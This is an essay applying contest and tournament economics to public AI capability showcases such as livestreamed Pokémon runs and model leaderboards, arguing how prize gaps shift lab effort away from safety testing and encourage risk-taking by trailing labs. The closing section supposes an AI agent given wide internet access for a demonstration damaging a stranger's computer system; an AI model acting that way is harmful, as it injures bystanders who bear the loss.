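# Public Capability Showcases as Contests Between AI Labs, and Their Effect on Safety

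## What a public showcase is and when it becomes a contest

AI companies often demonstrate their models in public. The models play video games, face human champions, attempt olympiad problems, or appear on leaderboards that rank them by test scores or users' votes. These demonstrations give people some evidence of what the models can do, and they also serve as advertising. Because several companies build similar models, people tend to judge each demonstration against a rival's.

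In spring 2025, two channels on the streaming site Twitch showed language models trying to finish Pokémon games from the 1990s. Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon Red on a channel run by an Anthropic employee. Google's Gemini played the nearly identical Pokémon Blue on a channel run by Joel Z, a software engineer with no tie to Google. Viewers compared the two. On 18 April Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, posted that Gemini had earned its fifth badge while the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. The two harnesses differed enough that nobody could tell how much of the lead was due to Gemini itself. When Gemini finished the game, Google's chief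 executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a clip of the victory, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. On the channel's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), Joel Z explained that he had restarted the game "by popular request" so that people could watch both models side by side, but he asked them not to treat it as a serious competition.

A showcase is a public demonstration of an AI system's ability that outsiders compare with rivals' demonstrations. In a contest, participants spend resources to win prizes that depend on their relative performance. A showcase becomes a contest when something of value depends on the comparison and the participants spend time or money to influence it. The Pokémon streams were a weak contest by that test, because Google had some publicity to gain but an engineer from outside the company did much of the work.

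### Three kinds of showcase

In an organised tournament, one body sets common rules and records the results. Kaggle Game Arena, where models play games against each other, is an example. Leaderboards also count, although they have no end date. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Common rules remove one source of unfairness, but they don't determine which models a lab enters or how many.

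Parallel demonstrations have no organiser. Each developer chooses the game, the harness and the starting date, and the audience ranks the results, as it did with the Pokémon streams.

A single lab can claim to be first by announcing that its system has done, or soon will do, something no other system has done. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok 5, an upcoming model from his company xAI, could beat the world's best human team at the video game League of Legends. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* described the challenge, which named the reigning champions, T1, and a match planned for 2026. The opponents in such a match are human, but the labs are competing to be the first whose system wins one. A comparison between systems can also lead to a claim to be first. Once Gemini had finished its game ahead of Claude, Google could announce a first as well as try to win the comparison.

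Games have long been the favourite setting for public showcases. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, told NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that games interest AI researchers because they reflect so much of human thinking. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in May 1997, and IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. DeepMind presented AlphaStar's StarCraft II victories in January 2019, and OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 team OG that April. Meta announced Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, in November 2022. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red that August. GPT-6 Astra completed Portal in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That September,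 *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported a developer's claim that Jev, a decision model coached by Claude Opus 5, had finished Pokémon Red.

### The parts of the contest

The players are usually labs, though an outsider like Joel Z can play on a lab's behalf without being asked. Their actions include training the model, building the harness, choosing what to enter and deciding when to announce. What the audience sees is measured performance: badges, votes, games won. In the simplest form,

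measured performance = ability + effort + noise,

where effort means work aimed at this particular showcase, and noise is the part of a measured result that comes from luck and not from ability or effort. The audience compares the results, and the comparison settles the prize, meaning whatever of value goes to participants according to how they placed.

Chance can change the order of closely ranked models on a leaderboard. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) submitted identical copies of a model to Arena, and one copy landed several places above the other. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that experiment and reports that, at the time of writing, the model ranked 1st won only 58% of its comparisons against the model ranked 20th, a gap small enough to explain the result. As a rough calculation, suppose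 the nineteen steps between those two models are equal and each model collects 10,000 votes. Two neighbours then differ by about 0.4 percentage points in their true win rate, while chance alone moves the measured difference by about 0.7 points, so the weaker model would come out ahead roughly one time in four.

Fixed tests have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined the leaderboards of 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In 12 of them, the top tier held more than one model, so there was no clear single leader. In 7, the correction to the leader's score for the winner's curse exceeded one percentage point. The winner's curse occurs because the model at the top of a noisy ranking is there partly by luck, so its score overstates its ability. Livestreams have even fewer safeguards against luck, because one playthrough can last weeks and viewers often judge a model on a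 single run.

The live audience does not need to be large. When TechRadar checked, just over 70 people were watching Claude play and just over 100 were watching Gemini. Most people who knew of the rivalry presumably heard about it from company staff and the press.

### What first place is worth

The prize can be customers, investment, recruits or prestige. The prize gap, the difference in value between finishing first and second, matters most for a contest, but the available evidence mostly doesn't measure it.

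The best figures on customers come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of different models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched its traffic to Arena ratings and found that models within 150 rating points of the leader received 70% of the tokens (the units of text in which the industry measures usage). This suggests a reward for being near the front, but it is almost no help in estimating the extra reward for being first, because the 150-point band is very wide. On Arena's scale, the 58% win rate that Hays and colleagues report corresponds to a gap of only about 56 points, so more than twenty models probably fell within the band.

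It also does not show that rankings cause usage. A better model will rank higher and attract more users even if no user looks at the ranking, and Raman and colleagues do not claim a causal effect. They also found that customers spread out across developers between January 2025 and August 2026, as the effective number of developers in use, a count that gives more weight to those with larger shares, rose 2.7-fold. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that seven in ten OpenRouter accounts use at least two providers. Customers who already use two providers can shift some of their work when the ranking changes, but they have little reason to move all of it to the winner. This evidence generalises only so far, because Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski estimate that OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's AI usage, and its users are probably more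 expert than most. People who have only ever used one chatbot may behave quite differently.

Interviews give a similar impression. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, who deeply distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, and chose models mainly on the advice of peers. The sample is small and researchers are not typical buyers, but the finding casts some doubt on the idea that the market follows leaderboard rankings.

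The evidence on investors is indirect. Borri and colleagues sorted listed companies by how closely their share prices moved with growth in AI usage. Over the five days around a release by a frontier lab (one of the developers of the most advanced models), shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced the difference to 0.9% and made it statistically weaker. Other labs' releases had smaller effects. Investors therefore respond to frontier releases, but the study does not measure what the releasing lab itself gained. A release also brings both a new product and a new ranking, so investors may be responding to either.

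Single episodes are no easier to interpret. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model had quickly topped LMArena and asked whether the launch was a turning point. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, were flat that day. They had risen 3.1% the day before, which The Daily Upside attributed to news that Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had bought a stake. Someone who looked only at the week's share price could easily have attributed that gain to the model instead.

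Recruits and prestige are harder to measure. Good engineers plausibly want to work for the leading lab, but this is an assumption rather than a measurement. There is some interview evidence for prestige. Language-processing researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt none.

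Labs' behaviour provides another kind of evidence. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had let a small group of favoured providers test many variants in private and release only the best performer. Providers who do this must think a higher rank is worth something, but it may not be worth much, since an extra variant may cost a large lab very little. On balance, the evidence supports a real benefit from being among the leaders. Several of contest theory's predictions about labs depend on a large additional benefit from being exactly first, which remains an assumption.

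### Why rank can matter more than the level reached

Most people cannot interpret a raw result. Someone who has never played Pokémon Blue won't know whether five badges is a good result, but can easily see that it beats three. Some rewards also depend on rank. The Daily Upside noted that traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave Gemini an 89% chance of being the "best" model at the end of 2025, and a bet like that pays the same however large the winner's lead. Once two models have finished the same game, only the date, the cost and the amount of help are left to compare.

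Economists call a contest in which only the order of finish decides the prizes a rank-order tournament. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use this structure to model labs that compete on a benchmark. Each lab has a model of some underlying quality and can raise its score with effort specific to that benchmark. Its payoff is

U = R(rank) − c(e),

where R(rank) is the reward for the place it takes and c(e) is the cost of its effort e. In the winner-take-all case only first place pays anything. Suppose, less extremely, that first place is worth 10 and second place 4. A lab that trails by one point gains 6 from a two-point improvement, before costs. A lab that already leads by twenty points gains nothing from the same improvement, even though its users would get an equally better model.

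Raman and colleagues instead assume that labs care about their average chance of beating each rival in a head-to-head comparison, so every improvement brings a small gain and first place carries no bonus. Which assumption fits better depends on who is rewarding the labs. Winner-take-all rewards suit a claim to be first, since only one lab can make it truthfully. Gradual rewards seem to fit better when customers spread their work over several models.

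Very little of this theory concerns showcases directly. The closest models are recent and deal with leaderboards. Hays and colleagues study leaderboards with noisy voting, where labs gain only from coming first, overall or in a class such as open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a single lab, with no rival, that divides its effort according to how a benchmark weights its items; noise discourages the lab if it is risk-averse. These results apply to a livestream only by analogy, because a leaderboard's organiser fixes the scoring in advance, whereas a streamer can alter the harness halfway through a run and viewers can rank the runs however they like.

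### How a contest over showcases could affect safety

A model playing Pokémon harms nobody, whether it plays well or badly. If showcases affect safety, it is because of what labs do to win them and what the public concludes from them.

One way a showcase can affect safety is by taking resources from safety effort, which is the time, staff and compute that a lab spends on testing a system and making it less likely to cause harm. Engineers who spend a month preparing a demonstration cannot spend that month testing. But if the demonstration replaces other marketing, safety effort stays the same.

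A lab can also take more risk to win the prize, such as by announcing before its tests are complete or entering a system whose behaviour it understands poorly. The lab collects the prize if the gamble succeeds, while users and bystanders bear part of the damage if it fails. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. A lab that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than users and bystanders would want.

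The remaining way a showcase can affect safety is by distorting the public's picture of what AI systems can do. If much of the performance came from a harness, or the audience saw only the best of many attempts, customers may trust a model with tasks it cannot handle. A showcase can also lead people to underestimate AI systems. Claude spent long stretches stuck in a cave called Mt. Moon, and a viewer who saw only that might conclude that such systems are too weak to need much oversight. But getting lost in a cave is poor evidence about a model's skill at other tasks, such as writing software.

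## How the prize for first place sets effort, and what it draws effort away from

Whether showcases take resources from safety work depends first on how much effort they attract. Economists usually begin with a model that Lazear and Rosen (1981) built in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain pay inside companies. A vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, although their skills don't improve that much in a day. Lazear and Rosen treated the president's salary as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work harder. They wrote about employees, but their model needs only rivals, effort, luck and a reward for coming first, and a showcase has all of these.

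### Two equal labs

Suppose that two labs of equal ability enter the same showcase. The winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂. Each lab chooses an effort e, which costs it C(e), and its measured performance is ability plus effort plus noise. Lab A wins if its lead in effort is larger than lab B's advantage in luck. If G(d) is the chance that a lead of d is large enough, lab A's expected payoff is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) · G(eA − eB) − C(eA).

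Lab A should add effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in. Another unit raises the chance of winning by g(eA − eB), where g is the density of the noise in the score difference, meaning how thickly the possible differences in luck cluster around a given value. Lab B faces the same problem. In equilibrium the two labs therefore choose the same effort, the difference between them is zero, and

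C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

Contestants raise their effort until its marginal cost equals the prize gap times the density of noise at zero. That density measures the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It is high when near-ties are common, because a little more effort then often changes the winner.

Suppose the cost of effort e is e²/2, so that the marginal cost is e, and the prize gap is 10. If the noise in the score difference is normal with a standard deviation of 2, its density at zero is about 0.2, and each lab chooses an effort of about 2.0. With a standard deviation of 4, the density is half as high and effort falls to about 1.0. Labs should therefore put less work into a showcase if they know its result is mostly luck.

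Effort depends on the gap between the prizes, not on their size. Prizes of 110 and 100 produce the same effort as prizes of 10 and 0, though more labs would enter for the larger pair. Neither lab gains an advantage over the other from this effort. With a standard deviation of 2, effort costs each lab 2, and each wins half the time, as it would if neither had made any effort.

Effort rises as noise shrinks, but only until the equilibrium breaks down. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an effort of about 4, which costs each lab 8 for an even chance of an extra 10, so either lab would do better to give up. But if one gives up, the other can reduce its effort, and then the first has a reason to compete again, so no pair of efforts is stable. Lazear and Rosen therefore limited their results to contests in which chance plays a significant part.

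They also found that the prizes could produce the efficient amount of effort, because employers compete for workers. An employer who sets too large a gap between prizes makes people work harder than their output is worth and loses them to a rival firm. In a public showcase, the gap comes from the reactions of journalists, customers and investors, none of whom choose it with the labs' effort in mind. So even if the formula for effort applies to showcases, the efficiency result doesn't.

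### More than two labs

Another standard model, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, treats a contest as a kind of lottery in which spending buys tickets. A lab's chance of winning is its own share of everyone's spending. If lab i spends Gᵢ and the prize is worth V, its expected payoff is

V · Gᵢ / (G₁ + … + Gₙ) − Gᵢ.

One more unit of spending raises the lab's chance by the others' spending divided by the square of total spending. The lab stops when V times that amount equals 1. With n identical labs, the others spend (n − 1)G and the total is nG, which gives

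G = V(n − 1)/n².

If the prize is worth V = 100, two labs spend 25 each, for a total of 50. Four labs spend 18.75 each, for a total of 75, and ten spend 9 each, for a total of 90. Each lab spends less as more labs compete, because its chance of winning falls, but their total spending rises as a share of the prize's value.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general version, in which each lab's spending is raised to a power ε between 0 and 1 before it counts. Equilibrium spending is then ε times as large as in the simpler version. At ε = ½ the two labs spend 12.5 each, and at ε = 0 spending has no effect on who wins, so neither lab spends anything. The exponent is another measure of decisiveness, so in both models labs work harder when effort reliably improves their rank.

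Whether the total of 75 is a waste depends on how the four labs use it. Users get much of the benefit if it goes into making the models better in general, but if it goes into software tuned to a single game from the 1990s, most of the value disappears when the game is over.

Concentrating the rewards on first place does not always produce the most effort. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) studied how to divide a fixed prize fund among equally able players to get the most total effort. If extreme luck is rare, as it is when the noise in the results is normally distributed, the winner should get everything. But if the noise has heavy tails, so that luck occasionally puts someone far ahead, a little extra effort seldom changes who comes first. Spreading the prizes over more ranks then works better, and for some kinds of noise the best scheme rewards everyone except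 the player in last place. A leaderboard averages thousands of votes, which keeps extreme luck rare. The time a model needs to finish a livestreamed game may depend on a few lucky escapes, and if so, a winner-take-all reward would be a poor way to draw effort into livestreams.

### Why a large lead discourages both sides

So far the labs have had equal ability. If lab A has a head start in the two-lab tournament with a standard deviation of 2, the same condition still determines effort, but we evaluate the density at the size of the lead instead of at zero.

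| Lab A's lead in ability | Effort by each lab | Lab A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 98% |

The weaker lab gives up and the stronger lab eases off for the same reason. Extra effort by either lab changes who wins only if luck almost exactly cancels the stronger lab's lead, which is equally unlikely for both. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-Gonzalez and Mukherjee, 2023), a survey, lists low effort among the frequent results of unequal ability. In some models, however, a small difference in ability raises total effort.

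For showcases, the effect implies that a lab with a very large lead has little reason to cut corners to protect it, and its distant rivals have little reason to chase. The pressure should be greatest when several labs are close. A lab that is well behind can also gamble instead of working harder, but that choice is separate from how much effort it makes.

### What programmers did in real contests

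Researchers can't vary the number of frontier labs at random, but programming contests come closer to an experiment. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) analyzes 755 contests with 2,775 contestants, held on the platform TopCoder between 2005 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and the top two in each virtual room of up to 20 people won cash. TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random, and room size was unrelated to their skill, so the researchers could isolate the effect of extra rivals.

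Going from 17 competitors to 19 made almost no difference to the weakest contestants, lowered the scores of those in the middle, and raised the scores of the very best, who accounted for roughly 5% of the observations. The theory predicted this. When there are more rivals, a middling contestant has less to gain from trying, while the strongest still expect to win and work harder to stay ahead. In simulations based on the fitted model, increasing a room from 14 people to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the top score by 386.

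A newer TopCoder study, *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, compared coders just above and just below the boundary between the platform's two skill divisions. Those just above it face much stronger opponents. The study covered 1,677 coders in 38 matches and again found that people try less hard against far better opponents.

Boudreau and colleagues also estimated from the scores that places as low as tenth were worth something to contestants, although only the top two received money. Contestants said in interviews that they valued the recognition, and employers such as Google and Microsoft used the ratings to look for talent. If the same holds for labs, third or fifth place may be worth more than a winner-take-all model assumes, and the pressure to be first may be weaker.

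Public showcases and Kaggle contests both have a ranking that everyone can watch as it changes. In Kaggle contests, teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 of these contests, which had an average of 894 teams and an average prize of about $30,000. All 57 had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall fitted a model of the teams' decisions and used it to calculate what would have happened without one. They estimated that the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, mostly because strong teams kept going for longer.

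They then ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They set up 44 identical ten-day contests, each with five invited students and a $50 gift card as the prize, and displayed a leaderboard in half of them. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without, and the best score was also higher with a leaderboard. Such a large effect with such a small prize suggests that the students cared about the ranking itself.

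In the Kaggle data, teams were more likely to quit the further they fell behind the leader, but this pattern disappeared among teams with scores in the top quarter. When somebody raised the top score sharply, submissions fell by about 2% overall but rose by about 5% among teams that went on to finish in the top ten. The 5% figure needs some caution because teams that keep submitting are more likely to reach the top ten, so the comparison partly selects for teams that did not give up.

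Lemus and Marshall also report that in most contests the teams' total costs exceeded the prize. That would be more waste than Tullock's formula allows, but the calculation probably overstates the waste. It assigns every submission the average cost, whereas in their model a team that faces an unusually high cost quits instead of submitting.

Unlike these contestants, labs are few, spend months instead of minutes, and have shareholders. The direction of the effects seems most likely to carry over, which is that a visible ranking raises effort, mainly among those who might win. The badge count on a Pokémon stream is a visible ranking, and it lets a lab claim a small victory long before the game ends, as Google's Logan Kilpatrick did at the fifth badge. A later paper, *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025), found that contest sponsors can get better results by making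 prizes depend on what happens along the way instead of on the final ranking alone. Publicity for each badge may unintentionally work like such a prize.

### What happens to work that nobody scores

A showcase takes resources from safety only when the same engineers and computers could work on either. A toy model makes this conflict precise, but it is an illustration, not a published result.

Each of two labs has a budget of 1. One lab spends x on performance in the showcase and the remaining 1 − x on safety, while its rival spends y on performance. The chance of winning follows Tullock's rule, and safety work has diminishing returns:

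payoff = V · x/(x + y) + b · ln(1 − x).

Here V is the prize gap and b is how much the lab itself gains from being safe, for instance by avoiding lawsuits. Moving a little more of the budget to performance gains V · y/(x + y)² and loses b/(1 − x). When the labs are identical, x equals y and the gain becomes V/(4x). Setting this equal to the loss gives

x = V/(V + 4b).

With b = 1 and a prize of V = 4, each lab spends half its budget on safety. If V rises to 12, the safety share falls to 25%, and neither lab is any more likely to win than before. Each lab's payoff is then about 4.6, whereas it would be about 5.3 if both had stayed at 50%. But if only one lab stays at 50%, its rival can get about 5.8 by putting 74% of its budget into performance. These payoffs leave out any harm to other people.

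Adding rivals does not make each lab less safe in this model. Going from two labs to four, with V still at 12, raises each lab's safety share slightly, to about 31%, because any one lab's effort is less likely to win first place.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the general argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a stronger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others, and the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. In their best-known example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A school can change how it pays its teachers, but no single body can change how a showcase rewards labs, because the reward comes from the public.

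The argument assumes that work on the score takes effort away from safety work, which is not always true. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can raise its score and also make it less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for. The conflict is sharper for work such as testing a finished system for dangerous behaviour, which takes time and adds nothing to the score.

A more serious objection is that customers may pay for safety. A company whose AI system deletes its files or leaks its data loses money, and has good reason to choose a more careful supplier next time. In the toy model, this demand for safety raises b, and the safety share depends only on the ratio of V to b. If V has tripled from 4 to 12, tripling b restores the safety share to 50%.

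This objection holds, but only for safety that customers can observe and that protects them. A buyer has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a model's misuse. The size of b is also unknown. Votes on Arena and traffic on OpenRouter do not separate a model's safety from the rest of its appeal, so they cannot settle whether customers' demand for safety keeps up with the prize for winning.

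### When the score has many parts

Real leaderboards measure several abilities, and a lab must decide which to improve. Raman and colleagues modelled that decision directly, so their results concern leaderboards and need no borrowing from studies of employees or programmers. In their model, each lab divides its investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. A production function, which differs from lab to lab, determines how much ability the investment yields. Lab i's payoff is

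average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(total investment),

where θᵢₖ is lab i's ability in category k, wₖ is the weight of that category, and σ turns a lead into a chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Although first place carries no bonus here, the equilibrium can break down as it does in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. If σ is so steep that a tiny lead wins almost every comparison, a lab that is behind may always want to leap ahead, and the labs never settle.

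When an equilibrium exists, labs with identical production functions can end up with identical abilities, and under some further conditions similar labs end up with similar abilities. Labs with different strengths may specialise. In one example, two labs compete on two equally weighted abilities, and each is four times as productive as its rival in a different one. Each lab invests only in its stronger ability, because the first unit invested in the weaker one would return only half a unit.

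But a shared scoring rule can lead labs to build similar models even when their production functions differ. Raman and colleagues give another example in which two labs need quite different inputs to improve the same ability. One category carries 65% of the weight, so each lab buys whichever input helps most with that category, and the resulting profiles are almost perfectly proportional to each other.

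Labs converge in overall level, as opposed to their mix of abilities, if returns diminish and if labs that trail in a category keep improving there in proportion to how far behind they are.

Raman and colleagues analysed Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations, and OpenRouter traffic from January 2025 to September 2026, covering 408 models. They focused on eight Arena categories: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

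After allowing for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, the study found no sign that developers were converging on a common profile. The average similarity between two developers was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, close to the −0.051 obtained by shuffling the data at random. Some developers did cluster, with Google and Meta relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, and OpenAI and Anthropic relatively strong in instruction following and longer queries. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Overall specialisation rose and then fell.

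Developers improved most where they lagged. Across 106 changes of flagship model by 12 developers, trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category went with 4.8 points more improvement in that category. Chance could account for some of this, since a model that scores badly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores better. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate barely changed. They also split a set of votes in half to see how large a false effect chance alone would create, and found about 1 point of improvement per 10 points of gap. The catch-up looks real, but competition may not be the cause. It may be easier to improve at something that other labs have already shown how to do.

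The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Usage also spread out, with the effective number of models in use on OpenRouter rising 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

Crowding matters for effort because of the discouragement effect. If the gaps between labs shrink and the noise stays the same, extra effort is more likely to change the order, and Lazear and Rosen's formula implies that labs will work harder for any given prize gap. This is an inference from combining the two studies, since Raman and colleagues did not measure effort. The wider spread of usage may also mean that the prize gap has been shrinking.

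None of the eight categories is safety, although instruction following overlaps with it. In Raman and colleagues' model, whoever runs the evaluation chooses the weights, and giving an ability more weight makes it more worthwhile to improve. The same should hold for safety if somebody can score it. Suppose each unit of safety work in the toy model counted half as much towards the showcase score as a unit of performance. With V = 12 and b = 1, the safety share would rise from 25% back to 50%, with no change in what customers pay for. A real safety score would cover only the failures its designers thought to test for, and labs would still have the same reason to neglect the rest.

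## Why a lab that is behind takes bigger risks

A lab that is behind in a showcase can improve its chance of winning by making its result less predictable, even if its model does no better on average. This is because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little when only the order of finish counts. For example, the engineers behind a trailing Pokémon run could have the model head straight for the next gym instead of strengthening its team first. That will probably fail and waste a day, but the model would probably lose anyway if it kept a steady pace.

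### How much a gamble is worth

Suppose lab A is one unit behind lab B in ability, both make the same effort, and the noise in the score difference is normally distributed. Lab A wins 16% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 37% of the time if the standard deviation is 3, although its average result is the same in both cases. Lab B's chance falls from 84% to 63%, so lab B would prefer less noise.

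Lab B can't do much about this, because the noise in the score difference includes both labs' luck. If each lab's result starts with a standard deviation of 0.7, lab A can raise the standard deviation of the difference to 3 by raising its own to about 2.9. Lab B's best defence may be to copy lab A. If both use the same new harness, for instance, a flaw in it will slow both down.

The value of the gamble depends on how far behind lab A is.

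| Lab A's deficit | Chance of winning, standard deviation 1 | Chance of winning, standard deviation 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 21 |
| 2 | 2% | 25% | 23 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 16 |
| 5 | almost 0% | 5% | 5 |

The gain is largest, at about 24 points, for a lab about 1.6 units behind. A lab that is level with its rival gains nothing, and one that is very far behind would need a much larger gamble to have a real chance. As long as good and bad luck are equally likely, the weaker lab's chance of winning stays below 50%, however much noise there is.

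### When labs choose both effort and luck

Equally matched labs may still want more noise, because it lets them work less. In the two-lab tournament with a prize gap of 10, doubling the noise's standard deviation from 2 to 4 halves each lab's effort. If the loser gets nothing, this raises each lab's expected payoff from about 3 to about 4.5. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) concludes more generally that if contestants can add variance without penalty, they will add a lot of it and make little effort.

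People follow this logic only partly. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) describes an experiment by Petra Nieken in which pairs of contestants first chose low or high variance and then chose how much effort to make. Those who chose high variance made less effort, as Hvide predicted, but after 27 rounds about half of the contestants had still not settled on high variance.

Adding variance does not always reduce effort, even in theory. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models identical contestants who choose their effort and any noise that averages zero, provided that their output never falls below zero. Effort gives these contestants room to gamble, because without effort their output would average zero, and an output that averages zero and never falls below it must always be zero. Kim and colleagues found that giving the whole prize to the winner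 maximises expected output for a wide range of cost functions. Drugov and Ryvkin had earlier found that sharing the prizes can increase effort when luck has heavy tails, but the contestants in their model could not choose their luck.

If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the equilibrium effort x in this model satisfies

x · c′(x) = V/n,

where c′(x) is the marginal cost of effort, V is the total prize money and n is the number of contestants. The division of the prizes does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect on effort. It does affect the spread of results. With four labs and a single prize, results range from zero to four times the average, and half of them are below half the average. If the top three labs share the money equally and the last gets nothing, no result exceeds one and a third times the average. In this case concentrating the prize makes results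 more variable and adds nothing to average output.

If each additional unit of effort is easier for a lab than the last, a single prize raises both the average and the variability of output. A contest designer who values output but dislikes variability then faces a trade-off. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) found the same pattern in a model where contestants choose the distribution of their results, at a cost that depends on the distribution. For a broad class of cost functions, more unequal prizes made output higher on average but riskier. In a public showcase nobody weighs this trade-off, because no single body sets the prize gap.

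Andersson and colleagues tested the effect of prizes on 237 people in Copenhagen. Groups of three competed under four prize schemes, each worth 360 Danish crowns in total. Participants could pay to raise the average of their result or to widen its spread, which made very high and very low results more likely. When the winner took everything, they bought a spread of 5.5 on average, compared with 3.8 to 4.8 under the schemes that shared the money.

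People made significantly more effort for the single prize than under the flattest scheme, which paid 150, 120 and 90 crowns, but not significantly more than under any other scheme. Average effort was 17.5 with the single prize and 13.8 with the flattest scheme, much closer together than the predicted 30 and 6. People who made more effort also tended to buy more spread, so they were not simply gambling instead of working.

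Extra risk can also be useful. In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) modelled scientists who choose between safe projects and risky ones that are worth more if they succeed. In their model, when many scientists must compete for prizes that go to a quarter of them, each chooses a project with a 25% chance of success. They see a benefit in this because many other incentives push scientists towards cautious work. A trailing lab that tries an unusual training method may likewise discover something valuable even if it loses the showcase.

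In another version of the model, scientists can decline to compete. Any successful project earns an ordinary reward, and prizes, again limited to at most a quarter of the field, add a bonus. If the bonus equals the ordinary reward, half of the scientists stay out and choose safe projects, while the others choose projects that succeed half the time. If the bonus is four times the ordinary reward, everyone competes and the chance of success falls to 25%. By analogy, a larger bonus for winning could make showcases riskier by drawing in labs that would otherwise have stayed out.

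### Do competitors who are behind really gamble?

The contestants in these models start level, so the models cannot show how a leader differs from a contestant who is behind. Weightlifting provides some evidence, because athletes must announce each weight before attempting it, which reveals how much risk they meant to take. A heavier weight is riskier because it raises both the score from a success and the chance of failure. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete had six attempts and could see the rankings after each round.

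Athletes in sixth place announced weights 1.8 kilograms heavier than athletes in first place did, a difference of about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Announced weights were lighter further down the ranking, and below 17th place they were no different from the leaders'. The table above shows a similar pattern, with the largest gains for a contestant who is behind but still within reach of the lead. Weightlifting is also a reasonable comparison for showcases because medals concentrate the rewards on the top few places.

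The effect does not appear in every contest. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams in a natural experiment where one side began at a disadvantage. It did not find support for the theoretical prediction that teams that were behind would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose.

One possible reason for such a result is that some contestants who are behind don't believe they are. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that overconfident contestants can take less risk than rational ones, because each thinks it is the favourite and sees noise as a threat. A public ranking should correct some of this overconfidence among labs, but there are many leaderboards, and several labs can each find one where they rank first.

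### Who pays when a gamble fails

A public flop mainly hurts the lab. If Grok 5 lost badly to T1 at League of Legends, xAI would be embarrassed, but nobody else would be much worse off. When a gamble harms other people, the harm to them is an externality. For example, a lab might give an AI agent wide access to the internet to make a demonstration more impressive. If the agent damages a stranger's computer system, the stranger may never recover the full loss.

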